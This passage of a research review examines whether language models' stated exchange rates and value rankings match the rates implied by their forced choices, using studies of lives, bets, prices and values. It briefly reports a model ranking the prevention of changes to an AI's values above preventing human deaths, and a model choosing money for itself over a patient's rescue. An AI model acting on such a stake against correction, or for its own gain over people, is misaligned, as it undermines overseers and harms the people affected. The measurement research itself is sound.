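Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, came closer to a test. They repeated part of the experiment, changing only the answer options so that the model could also say it was indifferent between the two outcomes. The high-level findings did not replicate. GPT-4o appeared to favour some nationalities heavily when it was forced to choose, but not when it could answer that it was indifferent.

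The change of format probably matters so much because models' answers to value questions generally change easily with presentation. In the same paper, the researchers put 180 international survey questions to five models and changed only the presentation, either reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of the answer's text. The answers often moved by more than the standard deviation across the 15 countries whose citizens had taken the survey.

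What does "indifferent" mean, though, when the subject is lives? It depends on the numbers. Khan and colleagues illustrate the original method with 10 lives in the United States against 10 in Nigeria, and for that pair indifference is exactly what a rate of one implies. Suppose the choice is between 10 lives in the United States and one in Japan. Anyone who counts lives equally should now pick the ten. A model that still answers "indifferent" has declined to compare, which is a different thing from valuing lives equally, and it would be just as wrong to read a rate of one into that answer as a rate of ten. To get a rate out of a neutral option, a researcher has to see at which quantities the model stops using it. (Researchers who rank abstract values face a similar problem when they add one.)

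There are still good reasons to keep the forced choice. Developers train chatbots to avoid offensive statements, and "equal" is the safe reply, as it is for a prejudiced person filling in a questionnaire. An automated system deciding where to send the only free ambulance also can't answer "equal". But many real decisions allow another option, such as passing the case to a human, and answers given with a neutral option are more relevant to those decisions.

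The cleanest way to compare stated and fitted rates would be to ask a person trade-off question, such as how many people saved in the United States would be as good as ten saved in Japan. An answer of "ten" is a stated rate of one, which could be compared directly with the fitted rate. Choosing "indifferent" from a menu is weaker evidence because it doesn't give a number.

### When a small lean becomes a large ratio

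Forcing a model to break ties does not by itself produce a large fitted exchange rate. If a model counts all lives equally and picks the larger group whenever the numbers differ, its fitted rate will be close to one, even if it always picks the Japanese patient when the numbers are equal. To produce a rate of ten, a model must choose one Japanese life over two, three or five American ones more than half of the time, which is hard to reconcile with counting lives equally.

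A better version starts from the fact that a bare ratio leaves out how sharply choices respond to quantity, as in the bench example. In the invented example, both lines had a slope of 0.5 and stood 1.15 apart. If every outcome has a variance of 1, the model picks one Japanese life over one American life 79% of the time. If both lines instead had a slope of 0.05 and stood 0.115 apart, the rate would still be ten, because 0.115/0.05 is still 2.3, but the model would pick the Japanese life only 53% of the time, a barely detectable preference.

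The rate in the flat case is also much more sensitive to small changes in the choices. If the 53% had been 51%, the rate would have fallen from ten to two. In the steeper case, a change of two percentage points only lowers it from ten to about eight. The researchers dropped any good whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05, but this does little to catch the problem, because a nearly flat line fits nearly flat points well. A published rate between lives should therefore include the slope, or at least the share of choices at equal numbers.

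#### Position near indifference

A model's tendency to favor one answer position makes its preferences look weaker than they are. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" in both orders of the options. Offered $3,000 or a car, it picked whichever was labeled A. In both orders, it chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. The researchers interpret the repeated A as a sign of indifference, because utilities fitted to choices pooled across both orders predicted held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without pooling.

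That reading seems right. The three amounts show only that the car is worth between $1,000 and $10,000 to the model, so any single figure is one point in a range whose highest value may be several times its lowest. If choices about lives have a similar range, a fitted exchange rate of three might mean very little.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures how the habit of choosing by position depends on the difficulty of the choice. Seven open models chose between pairs of investment portfolios, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often a model picked the same slot both times. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both risk and return. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the models had to trade higher return against higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were equally good by the fitted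 utilities. In that last case, individual models ranged from 27% to 59%.

Position has similar effects in other kinds of choice. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers 27 runs in which models chose between a model-written text and a rival text, and position decided a median of 40% of the items (range 8% to 84%). For Llama 3.1 70B, position decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own product descriptions. The model picked its own text in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the items where it chose the same text in both orders.

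Suppose a model would choose the better option 89% of the time if position had no effect, but has a pull towards A of 2.6 in log odds, about what the portfolio study estimated for Llama 3.1 8B when it reasoned before answering. The model then picks the better option 99% of the time when it is A and 37% of the time when it is B, so the pooled share falls to 68%. Two equal options still split evenly, so pooling does not move the indifference point, but the curve around that point becomes flatter and the estimate of the point less certain.

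A pull towards option A cannot explain why American lives came out below Japanese ones, because each country appears equally often as A and as B. The portfolio result supports the claim that choices near indifference contain little information, and that a ratio built on them could easily be off by a large factor. But it does not explain why the errors varied systematically with nationality, religion and race.

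### Rewording the question

A reader of Mazeika and colleagues' paper used their released code to repeat the GPT-4o experiments on lives, then changed the wording. The original options described only the people who survive, and the reader added the people who die, so that the model chose between saving 600 Christians while 500 Muslims die and saving 500 Muslims while 600 Christians die. If only one outcome can happen, both wordings describe the same choice.

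| GPT-4o's fitted rate | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but most of the difference between them disappeared. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between American and Japanese lives shrank by about 70%, and the gap between Christian and atheist lives by about 80%. Even with the original wording, the rerun gave a rate of 6.2 American lives per Japanese life, compared with roughly ten in the paper.

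The reader's explanation was that the original prompt has the model choose the better of two pieces of news, which it can do without ranking anybody's life. If a doctor cures someone of malaria in Nigeria, that is simply good news. In the United States, where malaria is very rare, the same news also means that someone caught it, and perhaps that an outbreak has begun, so someone can prefer the Nigerian news without taking a view on whose life is worth more.

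The paper's first author replied that the prompts were indeed meant to compare the states of the world that each piece of news implies. He thought the malaria problem didn't arise, because people everywhere suffer from terminal illnesses. The team had also tried adding that the patients "would otherwise die", which hardly changed the size of the utilities. He thought that wording made it clear enough that the choice was either/or.

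The reader answered that if the model had already understood the question this way, spelling out the deaths should have made little difference, but it made a large one. This is a strong objection that the reply doesn't answer. Still, the rerun doesn't establish that the model was judging news. The new wording names both groups in both options, so any pleasant or unpleasant association with a group's name partly cancels out. The "illegal aliens" result makes that explanation at least as plausible. Under either explanation, the rate of six or ten applies to only one phrasing of the question.

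In the same exchange, GPT-4o mini had to choose between $30 for itself and the rescue of one Muslim patient. It picked the money 68% of the time with the options in one order and almost never in the other. When the prompt stated the death explicitly, it chose the patient more than 99.9% of the time in both orders. When the first author ran the original prompt, the model chose the patient more than 95% of the time. When the reader tried again, the model's probabilities switched between two states, one with about 60% on the money and the other with about 90% on the patient. The probabilities behind a fitted rate can evidently change between runs of the same prompt, though the first author said the team's exchange rates were nearly identical from run to run.

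The first author also conceded that the exchange rates came much closer to one when the models could reason before choosing. He compared the two sets of results to fast and slow thinking in people and agreed that the models have no single utility function. A present-day model making serious decisions about lives would very likely reason first, so the large ratios mostly describe answers given without reasoning. Reasoning does not fix every problem with forced choice, however. In the portfolio experiments, it strengthened the bias towards the first option in three of four models and reversed it in the fourth.

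### The same choice inside different tasks

Mazeika and colleagues had tested their utilities by translating the prompts into six other languages, introducing typing errors, relabelling the options or putting unrelated software logs before the question. The utilities correlated highly across all of these variations, but none of them changed the task the model was doing.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same choices to five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, a Qwen3 model and two Llama models), either as bare questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. For the writing tasks, one line before the options named the task and another after them told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. The researchers collected more than 1.2 million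 choices over two experiments.

The experiment on utilities used 50 outcomes, including preventing one death or adding one year of life in each of seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved, nuclear war and the model's own shutdown. The researchers presented every pair of outcomes in both orders, ten times each, in all five settings. They fitted a Thurstonian model to each setting separately and fixed the outcome "no change" at zero in each to give the scales a common reference point.

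The overall order of outcomes barely changed between settings. Rank correlations averaged 0.96, which is about what one would expect when the list runs from nuclear war to a gift of a million dollars. Exchange rates varied much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. This ratio was 1.69 for the smaller Llama and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models. The rate between a human life and a large sum of money varied by a factor of 1.89. High correlations, such as those in Mazeika and colleagues' checks, are therefore weak evidence that exchange rates are stable.

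The factor compares the largest and smallest of five values, which would differ somewhat even if context had no effect. The typical difference between two settings was smaller, at 1.55. The researchers found that context mattered more than paraphrasing or random sampling, but they ran that control on a different task, in which a model compared countries on traits such as "vibes" and life expectancy. Changing the context there produced significant differences in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the sampling temperature, which controls randomness.

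Their rate is a different quantity from Mazeika and colleagues'. It divides one outcome's utility by another's, whereas the country rates give the numbers of people at which two utilities match. On the invented line for Japan, it takes about seven lives to reach twice the utility of one life. A shift of 2.47 in the first measure therefore can't simply be applied to a rate of ten in the second, although nothing obvious would protect a measure based on matching quantities from the same shifts. Ratios of utilities become very large when the denominator is close to "no change", which probably explains why one pair in twenty shifted by a factor of 38 or more.

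Outcomes about human life were among the less stable. For the Qwen model, the rankings of life outcomes in one pair of settings correlated at only 0.42, while Claude's correlations between settings never fell below 0.96. Claude was less stable on outcomes about its own situation. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog and for none in the other three settings.

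#### Which fitted rate should a stated rate match?

We have no special reason to treat the bare question as the true measure. In Trhlik and colleagues' data, it was the second most divergent of the five settings, after the Reddit post, and on the country traits it moved all five models towards the richer countries of the Global North. Even without a task, a model answers in some register, and here its reasoning resembled a formal essay.

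Suppose a model's stated exchange rate between lives in any two countries is 1, but its fitted rate across the five settings ranges from 1.2 to 3.0 American lives per Japanese life. The log ratio of the fitted rate to the stated rate then ranges from 0.18 to 1.10. A researcher who tried only the setting with the lowest rate would call the model consistent, while one who tried only the setting with the highest would report that it values a Japanese life three times as much as an American one. If the rates had ranged from 0.7 to 1.7, the two researchers would have disagreed about which nationality the model favours.

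Researchers should therefore ask for the stated rate in the same task as the choices and compare the two within each task. Stated rates also vary. The models Alexander and Kling tested more than doubled their answers to a question about taxes when they could reason first, a shift of the same order as the one between tasks. If researchers can collect only one stated rate, they can reasonably test whether it falls outside the whole range of fitted rates. By that test, GPT-4o's rate of 1.7 after rewording is weak evidence against a claim of equality, and 6.2 would be fairly strong evidence if it didn't depend on the phrasing.

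Some of the variation between tasks may also be appropriate. A model writing a Reddit post may pick the option that the post's author would pick, and a hotel-booking model should ignore price when an employer is paying. Trhlik and colleagues note that their design can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. Only a change in preferences would show that the model's stated rates misdescribe its values.

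### A dashboard that ranks without quantities

The best-known public measurements still use forced choice. The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika and several of his co-authors worked, put up its *AI Values Dashboard* in 2026. It shows how Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 rank prominent people, companies and countries. For each pair, the prompt asks questions such as which of two countries the model would rather see gain influence, or which of two people it trusts more to do the right thing. The model gives a brief reason and picks one.

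Each pair appears once in each order for every question. The scoring drops refusals and fits a single strength to each name, using the same mathematics as chess ratings. A lead of 400 points means that the model picks the higher-rated name ten times for every time it picks the other, not that the name is worth ten of the other. No question on the dashboard varies a quantity or concerns lives saved, so the data files contain rankings and no exchange rates in the sense of indifference points, despite having "exchange_rates" in their names.

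## Choosing a gamble or an offer against naming its price

The ten-to-one rates between lives came from a fitted curve, and much of the dispute was about that curve. A simpler comparison, which needs no fitting, is to ask someone to choose between two things and then to price each one separately. Each price is a stated rate in dollars. Someone who chooses A but puts a higher price on B has given two answers that can't both reflect the same preference, which psychologists call a preference reversal. They have known since 1971 that people do this often and mostly in one direction, and language models do it in the same direction.

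### What people do

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets with about the same expected value, which is the average payout over many plays. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both have an expected value of about $3.95. Subjects first chose one bet from each pair, and later saw each bet alone and named a price for it.

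In the first experiment, 173 students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the risky bet. When they chose the risky bet, they priced the safe one higher only 6% of the time.

Part of the effect comes from asking for a selling price. When a second group instead named the most they would pay for each bet, the two figures were 51% and 27%. Sellers priced the risky bets $3.56 above their expected value on average, while buyers priced them slightly below it. The effect persisted in a third experiment, in which 14 students played for real winnings and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before taking a final one. The two figures there were 56% and 11%.

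Lichtenstein and Slovic also transcribed an interview with a student who had chosen the safe bet three times out of three. He had priced it at 400 points each time, and the risky bet at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. A trader could repeatedly take points from someone with these preferences by selling him the risky bet for 550, letting him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buying that back for 400. The experimenters explained this to the subjects who were slowest to change their minds. Of the 11 they interviewed, two still refused to change any answer.

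Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 players staked their own money. Players priced the risky bet higher 81% of the time after choosing the safe one, and priced the safe bet higher 10% of the time after choosing the risky one. The game also included losing bets, which players could pay the dealer to take away. After choosing the bet with the large possible loss, players offered to pay more to be rid of it than the other bet 76% of the time. This rules out the explanation that people overprice bets because they would rather play than sell, since that preference would have made reversals on the losing bets less likely.

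### Why the form of the answer matters

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. A long shot needs a large adjustment, so its price stays too high. People have no such starting point when they choose between bets. The buying experiment, which used 49 varied pairs, supports this account. The larger the risky prize was relative to the safe one, the more often people priced the risky bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio was almost uncorrelated with their choices (−0.03). Differences in the possible loss correlated at 0.82 with choices but had no effect on prices.

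The casino report suggested that, in general, a feature counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. For example, a used-car buyer who has to name a counteroffer may give too much weight to the asking price and too little to the mileage.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, built a theory on this idea, in which attribute weights depend on the kind of question. A simple version scores a bet with chance $p$ of winning $x$ as

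$$\ln p + \theta \ln x$$

where θ is the weight on the prize. Take a 90% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $30. The safe bet's chance is three times as high and the risky bet's prize is three times as large, so the bets tie when θ is 1. If θ is 0.8 in choices, the safe bet wins. If θ rises to 1.2 in pricing, because the answer is itself a sum of money, the risky bet gets the higher price, $11.00 against $9.16. The exchange rate between chance and prize has changed with the question. When θ is 0.8, tripling the prize makes up for cutting the chance by a factor of 2.4. When θ is 1.2, it makes up for a factor of 3.7.

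The theory also holds that choices favour whichever feature people consider most important. In one problem, people compared a road safety programme that would leave 500 deaths a year and cost $55 million with one that would leave 570 and cost $12 million. The more expensive programme saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 a life. About two thirds of the people who chose between the programmes picked the more expensive one. Others saw the same problem with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally good. Hardly any of their figures implied that a life was worth that much.

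If language models behaved like this, their stated rates for serious harms should be lower than the rates their choices imply. In the diagnosis study by Yamin and colleagues, models mostly did the opposite, rating a missed diagnosis as worse when asked directly than their decisions implied. The comparison is loose because those models judged one patient at a time and never compared two programmes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the human explanation fully applies to models.

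Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, tested whether reversals came from people's prices or their choices by also offering them a choice between each bet and a sum of cash. Someone who prices a risky bet at $11 but chooses $9 in cash over it has overpriced the bet. Overpricing of the risky bet explained about two thirds of the reversals. Only about a tenth came from intransitive choices, in which people preferred the safe bet to the risky bet, the risky bet to the cash and the cash to the safe bet.

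Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) reported data inconsistent with contingent weighting, and proposed that the rule for combining chance and value changes between tasks, rather than the weights. In some of their conditions, people seemed to add chance and value when rating a bet's attractiveness and multiply them when pricing it. For example, if the risky prize above is raised to $35 and prizes are divided by 50 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1, adding gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 for the safe bet and 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 for the risky one. Multiplying gives 0.18 and 0.21, so the order flips although no weight has changed. On this account, dividing one fitted weight by another gives an exchange rate that holds only for the kind of question used to fit the weights.

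### The same test on four language models

In 2026 an independent researcher ran this experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of a safe and a risky bet, plus eight control pairs in which one bet was plainly better. For each pair, the researcher asked the model which bet it preferred and, in separate calls with no shared memory, what price it would sell each bet for. The researcher asked each question ten times in each of three formats, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

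Separate calls mean that no single choice belongs with any single price, so the researcher compared proportions. Let $q$ be the share of choices that went to the safe bet. Let $v$ be the probability that a randomly drawn price for the safe bet exceeds a randomly drawn price for the risky one, counting a tie as half. The inconsistency rate is

$$I = q(1-v) + (1-q)v$$

The first term covers the human pattern, choosing the safe bet but pricing the risky one higher, and the second covers the opposite pattern. Suppose a model chooses the safe bet 80% of the time, prices it higher 30% of the time and gives equal prices 10% of the time. Then $v$ is 0.35 and $I$ is 0.52 + 0.07, or 0.59. Some of that disagreement could come from pairing answers at random. But the model favours the safe bet in 80% of choices and only 35% of price comparisons, counting ties as half, so any pairing leaves a disagreement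 of at least 0.45, the difference between $q$ and $v$.

When probabilities were given as decimals, the average inconsistency was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning setting and 30.7% at the highest. The table lists these figures beside the human ones, recalculated as shares of all pairs of answers.

| Who answered | Answers that disagreed | Chose safe, priced risky higher | Chose risky, priced safe higher |
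|---|---|---|---|
| Students, selling, imaginary money | 45.6% | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Students, buying, imaginary money | 39.8% | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Students, selling, real money | 36.9% | 32.1% | 4.8% |
| Casino players, favourable bets | 43.4% | 38.2% | 5.2% |
| Four models, lowest reasoning | 48.4% | 38.9% | 9.5% |
| Four models, highest reasoning | 30.7% | 25.4% | 5.3% |

The resemblance is close, but the totals are not quite comparable. Each person gave both answers, whereas the models' answers come from separate calls, and a model choosing at random would score 50%. The split between the last two columns is better evidence, because random choices would make them equal.

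More reasoning did more to steady the models' answers than to make them consistent. Total inconsistency fell by about 18 percentage points between the two settings, but the part that no pairing could remove fell by only 7, from 34.2% to 27.1%. All four models improved, Claude most and GPT-5.5 least. Inconsistency was low on the control pairs, so the models could evidently compare bets when there was no trade-off. The models may have learned the pattern from the many published accounts of this experiment, and the design can't distinguish this from a tendency of their own.

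### Two ways of asking for a price

If the inconsistency comes from moving between a choice and a price, a model's answers to two questions that both ask for dollars should agree. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They were interested because shopping and travel assistants increasingly ask a model to turn a person's description of their tastes into dollar values, and then act on those values.

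Each prompt contained a statement from the user, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority." An item question described an item, such as a flight, without a price and asked for the most the user would pay. An offer question described two flights with listed prices and asked how much the price of the second would have to change for the user to be indifferent between the two flights.

Write $U(x)$ for the most the user would pay for item $x$. If buying it at price $p$ leaves the user better off by $U(x)-p$, the answer to the offer question, for item $x$ at price $p$ and item $y$ at price $q$, should be

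$$[U(y)-q]-[U(x)-p]$$

Suppose a model's maximum prices are $450 for a flight listed at $360 and $290 for one listed at $220. The user would be $90 better off buying the more expensive flight and $70 better off buying the cheaper one, so the cheaper flight would have to cost $20 less to be equally good. If the model answers "$60 less" to the offer question, the order is right but the amount is wrong. If it answers "$30 more", the order is reversed, and an assistant would book a different flight depending on which question it asked.

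Each of six models answered 300 questions 15 times, for 4,500 calls per model. This gave 48 comparisons between the two kinds of question. A comparison counted as a disagreement when the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The test for a reversal was stricter and required the two kinds of question to reliably favour different offers.

| Model | Answers reliably disagree | Preferred offer reversed |
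|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% |

GPT-5.5's two answers disagreed in amount on 40 of the 48 comparisons but reversed the preferred offer only once. Qwen's low figure probably reflects wider confidence intervals rather than greater consistency. Its answers to the flight questions fitted a single set of values worse than any other model's, which suggests that they varied more from call to call.

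To measure the disagreements, the researchers gave each item the single dollar value that best fitted all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, which many users could accept, but 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel rooms differed only in their star rating, from 0.5 to 5, and were listed at $100, $550 or $1,000 a night. The hotel errors may be larger because only the offer question shows these prices. Seeing "$1,000" may lead a model to value a room in the hundreds of dollars, whereas a model asked to price a half-star room has no such figure to go by. The study did not test this explanation.

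A model's answers to offer questions can also conflict with each other. The researchers tested this on only four changes, such as moving to a larger apartment. They split each change into smaller steps, asked about each step and added up the answers. GPT-OSS 120B's total differed from its answer for the whole change by about 8% of the price with two steps and by 36% with 16. The difference grew between two and 16 steps for all six models.

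Part of the disagreement could be reasonable. The formula assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user at any price, so it doesn't allow for a fixed budget. A user who can't spend more than $300 might have the same maximum price for two flights and still want a large discount before accepting the slower one. A model that takes the budget into account would fail the test while describing the user correctly. The three price-focused statements make a fixed budget more plausible, but it can hardly explain steps that don't add up.

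Both questions ask for a number, so the disagreements are all between stated rates. Ford and colleagues had no forced choices to compare with, while Reusens and colleagues worked out their hotel prices from choices alone. Disagreements between stated rates complicate any study that finds a gap between stated and choice-implied rates. If two direct questions about a hotel room give answers hundreds of dollars apart, a rate fitted to choices could match one and contradict the other.

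### Feelings about wins and losses

Researchers can also ask a model to rate an outcome. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine chatbots rate how it would feel to win or lose sums from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. The same models then chose between 50:50 gambles and sure amounts over the same range. Marks and Vollberg treat the ratings as one way to get a model to value outcomes, and don't claim that models feel anything.

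They fitted each model's ratings with a curve of the form $\beta x^{\rho}$, where $x$ is the sum of money. When each sum came in a separate prompt, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37. If ρ is 0.2, winning £10 scores only 1.6 times as high as winning £1. Unlike people in the same task, eight of the nine models rated wins more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings averaged 76% of the top score for small wins, but only 19% of the bottom score for small losses.

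The models' choices looked quite different from their ratings. Gemini rated the pleasure of winning £1 far above the pain of losing it, which would make a 50:50 bet to win or lose £1 an excellent deal. Yet when a gamble and a sure amount had the same expected value, most models took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of trials. Five of the nine models, including Gemini, followed expected value closely, taking at least 94% of the gambles that were better than the sure amount and at most 10% of those that were worse. For two models, the researchers also tried to predict the choices from the models' own ratings, but these predictions did not reliably beat predictions based on the money alone.

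Marks and Vollberg warn against concluding that the models keep separate values for rating and for choosing, because a choice always compares one outcome with another and a single rating does not. When the two models rated all the sums together in one prompt, their ratings came to resemble their choices. The value of ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so that winning £10 scored about seven to ten times as high as winning £1. The extra weight on wins disappeared for one model and reversed for the other.

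In 1971, one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students similarly said that his view of the risky bet changed when he saw it alone because "it wasn't being compared with something". The experiment on four models has the same weakness, since the models saw both bets when choosing but priced each one alone. Asking for both prices in one prompt would show how much of the inconsistency comes from the missing comparison.

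The preference for sure things also affects how to read that experiment. A capable model may well give two bets with equal expected values the same price, then choose the safe one every time as a tie-break. With ties counted as half, that model scores 0.5, and no pairing of its answers can lower the score. This is a much milder fault than choosing the safe bet while pricing the risky one higher. Some of the 28 pairs had nearly equal expected values, so part of the 30.7% that remained at the highest setting may come from such tie-breaks.

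### How much could noise explain?

Neither people nor models answer the same question identically every time, so some contradictions are bound to be accidents. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether accidents could account for all of them. Suppose that a share $p$ of answers come from people who truly prefer the safe bet, that choices go against the true preference at some fixed rate, and that prices do so at another. Let $a$ be the share who both chose the safe bet and priced it higher, and $d$ the share who did both for the risky bet. Let $b$ be the share with the usual reversal and $c$ the share with the opposite one. The two error rates then cancel out, leaving

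$$\frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)} = p(1-p)$$

The right-hand side can't be larger than 0.25, which it reaches when $p$ is one half. In the three experiments, the left-hand side was between 0.27 and 0.32, so no value of $p$ fits. The closest value, one half, would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but in the first experiment their rates were 42.5% and 3.1%.

This test assumes that everyone has the same error rates. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and shows that a single stable preference can look like a reversal. Suppose a woman values a gamble at $15 and can have $14 in cash instead. When she prices the gamble, her errors have a standard deviation of $1, so she names a price below $14 only 16% of the time. When she chooses, her errors have a standard deviation of $4, so she takes the cash 40%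 of the time. She appears to like the cash much more when choosing than when pricing, although her preference never changed.

If errors are as likely to go one way as the other, they can pull a share towards one half but never past it. Both of the woman's shares are below one half, and would be whatever the size of her errors. Errors like these could not explain why a person mostly chose the cash but mostly priced the gamble above it.

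The researchers applied several versions of this test to 323 earlier experiments on people, most of them on preference reversals, and to 424 newer ones. In 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer ones, people favoured the safe option more in choices than in valuations. But under the strictest version, which also assumes that tastes are spread symmetrically and are unrelated to error, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the newer ones were reliably inconsistent with stable preferences. Under weaker assumptions, hardly any were.

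Passing this test is weak evidence for stable preferences, because half of all possible pairs of shares pass it. The casino data pass because players chose the safe bet 47% of the time and priced it higher 14% of the time, both below one half. But noise can explain those figures only if the prices were almost free of error and about 43% of the choices were mistakes. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students gave no sign of choosing at random. They rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and their ratings averaged 2.9 out of 4 and were just as high when the price later contradicted the choice.

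Using newer experiments that recorded each person's choices and valuations, O'Donoghue and colleagues themselves found that noise alone could not explain the gap between the two. Their sharper test, which assumes that errors and tastes follow bell curves, rejected stable average preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. Unexpectedly, choices were more cautious than valuations in only about half of the groups and less cautious in the rest. Choices were more cautious when people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome bet, and less cautious when the bet had three outcomes. So in people the gap between choosing and valuing is real, but choices seem to be more cautious only for some kinds of problem.

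Noise can't explain Ford and colleagues' result for language models. They averaged 15 answers to each question and allowed for the remaining uncertainty. Chance alone should have produced disagreement in about 5% of comparisons, but the lowest rate they found was 42%.

The bets are harder to judge. However choices and prices are paired, an inconsistency of at least 34.2% remains at the lowest setting and 27.1% at the highest. This could still arise from models making more errors in one task than in the other. A model that chooses the safe bet 90% of the time and prices it higher 60% of the time contributes 30 points to that average, but could still have one stable preference and fairly noisy prices. Noise would have to work in an unusual way to produce the whole result, though, because almost all of the gaps between choices and prices ran in the same direction. The models would have to have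 preferred the safe bet in nearly every pair and priced erratically, or preferred the risky one and chosen erratically. Erratic choosing is hard to reconcile with how closely most of Marks and Vollberg's models followed expected value.

A researcher can put the same question to a model hundreds of times, which is almost impossible with people because they get bored and remember their answers. The researcher can then check, for each pair of options, whether the model chooses one option more than half the time but prices it higher less than half the time. Ten repeats are too few for this. If a model's true rate of choosing the safe bet is 65%, there is about a one in four chance that it will pick that bet in five or fewer of ten calls, but only about a one in a thousand chance that it will do so in 50 or fewer of 100 calls.

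## Rankings of values: abstract questions against dilemmas

Unlike bets and hotel rooms, privacy and honesty have no prices, so most studies of whether models' stated values match their choices compare rankings. Researchers rank a list of values twice, once from abstract questions and once from dilemmas, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree. Published correlations range from below zero to about 0.7, and a good part of that spread depends on whether the model may decline to pick a side.

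### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking of values leaves out how much more one value matters than another. Two assistants might both rank privacy above speed, even though one would delay a reply by an hour to keep a stranger's address secret and the other would delay it by only a minute.

The same exchange rate can also produce opposite rankings. The tenant who would pay £10 more a month for each minute off her commute values ten minutes at £100 a month. If a flat with a ten-minute shorter commute costs £30 more a month, she always takes it, and an observer would conclude that she ranks commute above rent. If it costs £300 more, she always takes the cheaper flat, and the observer would conclude the reverse.

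Decision analysts deal with this by "swing weighting". In UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a criterion's weight depends on both its importance and how far apart the best and worst options are on it. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which the weights people gave when asked directly how important something was did not respond to the size of the differences at stake, although standard theory requires them to.

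### Sixteen values and 3,000 dilemmas

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, drew sixteen values, including Privacy, Truthfulness, Care and Creativity, from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between two values named without context, for example "Which is more important to uphold: Privacy or Care?" They asked about every pair in both orders with each of five phrasings, for a total of 1,200 questions.

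The researchers built the dilemmas from 1,040 yes-or-no questions about AI risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each question into ten detailed situations, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of these. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking test results, but shutting it down would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values that support each action. Two people checked 150 of the dilemmas and rated how well the values supported the actions at 4.25 out of 5 on average.

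Choosing an action counts as a win for the values behind it over the values behind the rejected action. From these wins the researchers calculated an Elo rating for each value, the kind of score that chess players have, and ranked the values by it. They then compared this ranking with the one from the abstract questions, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

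Here d is the number of places a value moves between the two rankings and n is the number of values. Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. GPT-4o scored −0.115 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.318.

Both models ranked Privacy 14th in the abstract questions and first in the dilemmas. That 13-place difference lowers the Spearman correlation by 0.25 (6 × 169 / 4,080), so most of the disagreement comes from the other fifteen values. Each model's two rankings look unrelated rather than opposed, although both correlations are negative. Randomly shuffling sixteen values would give a correlation at least as far from zero as Claude's about a quarter of the time, and at least as far from zero as GPT-4o's about two thirds of the time.

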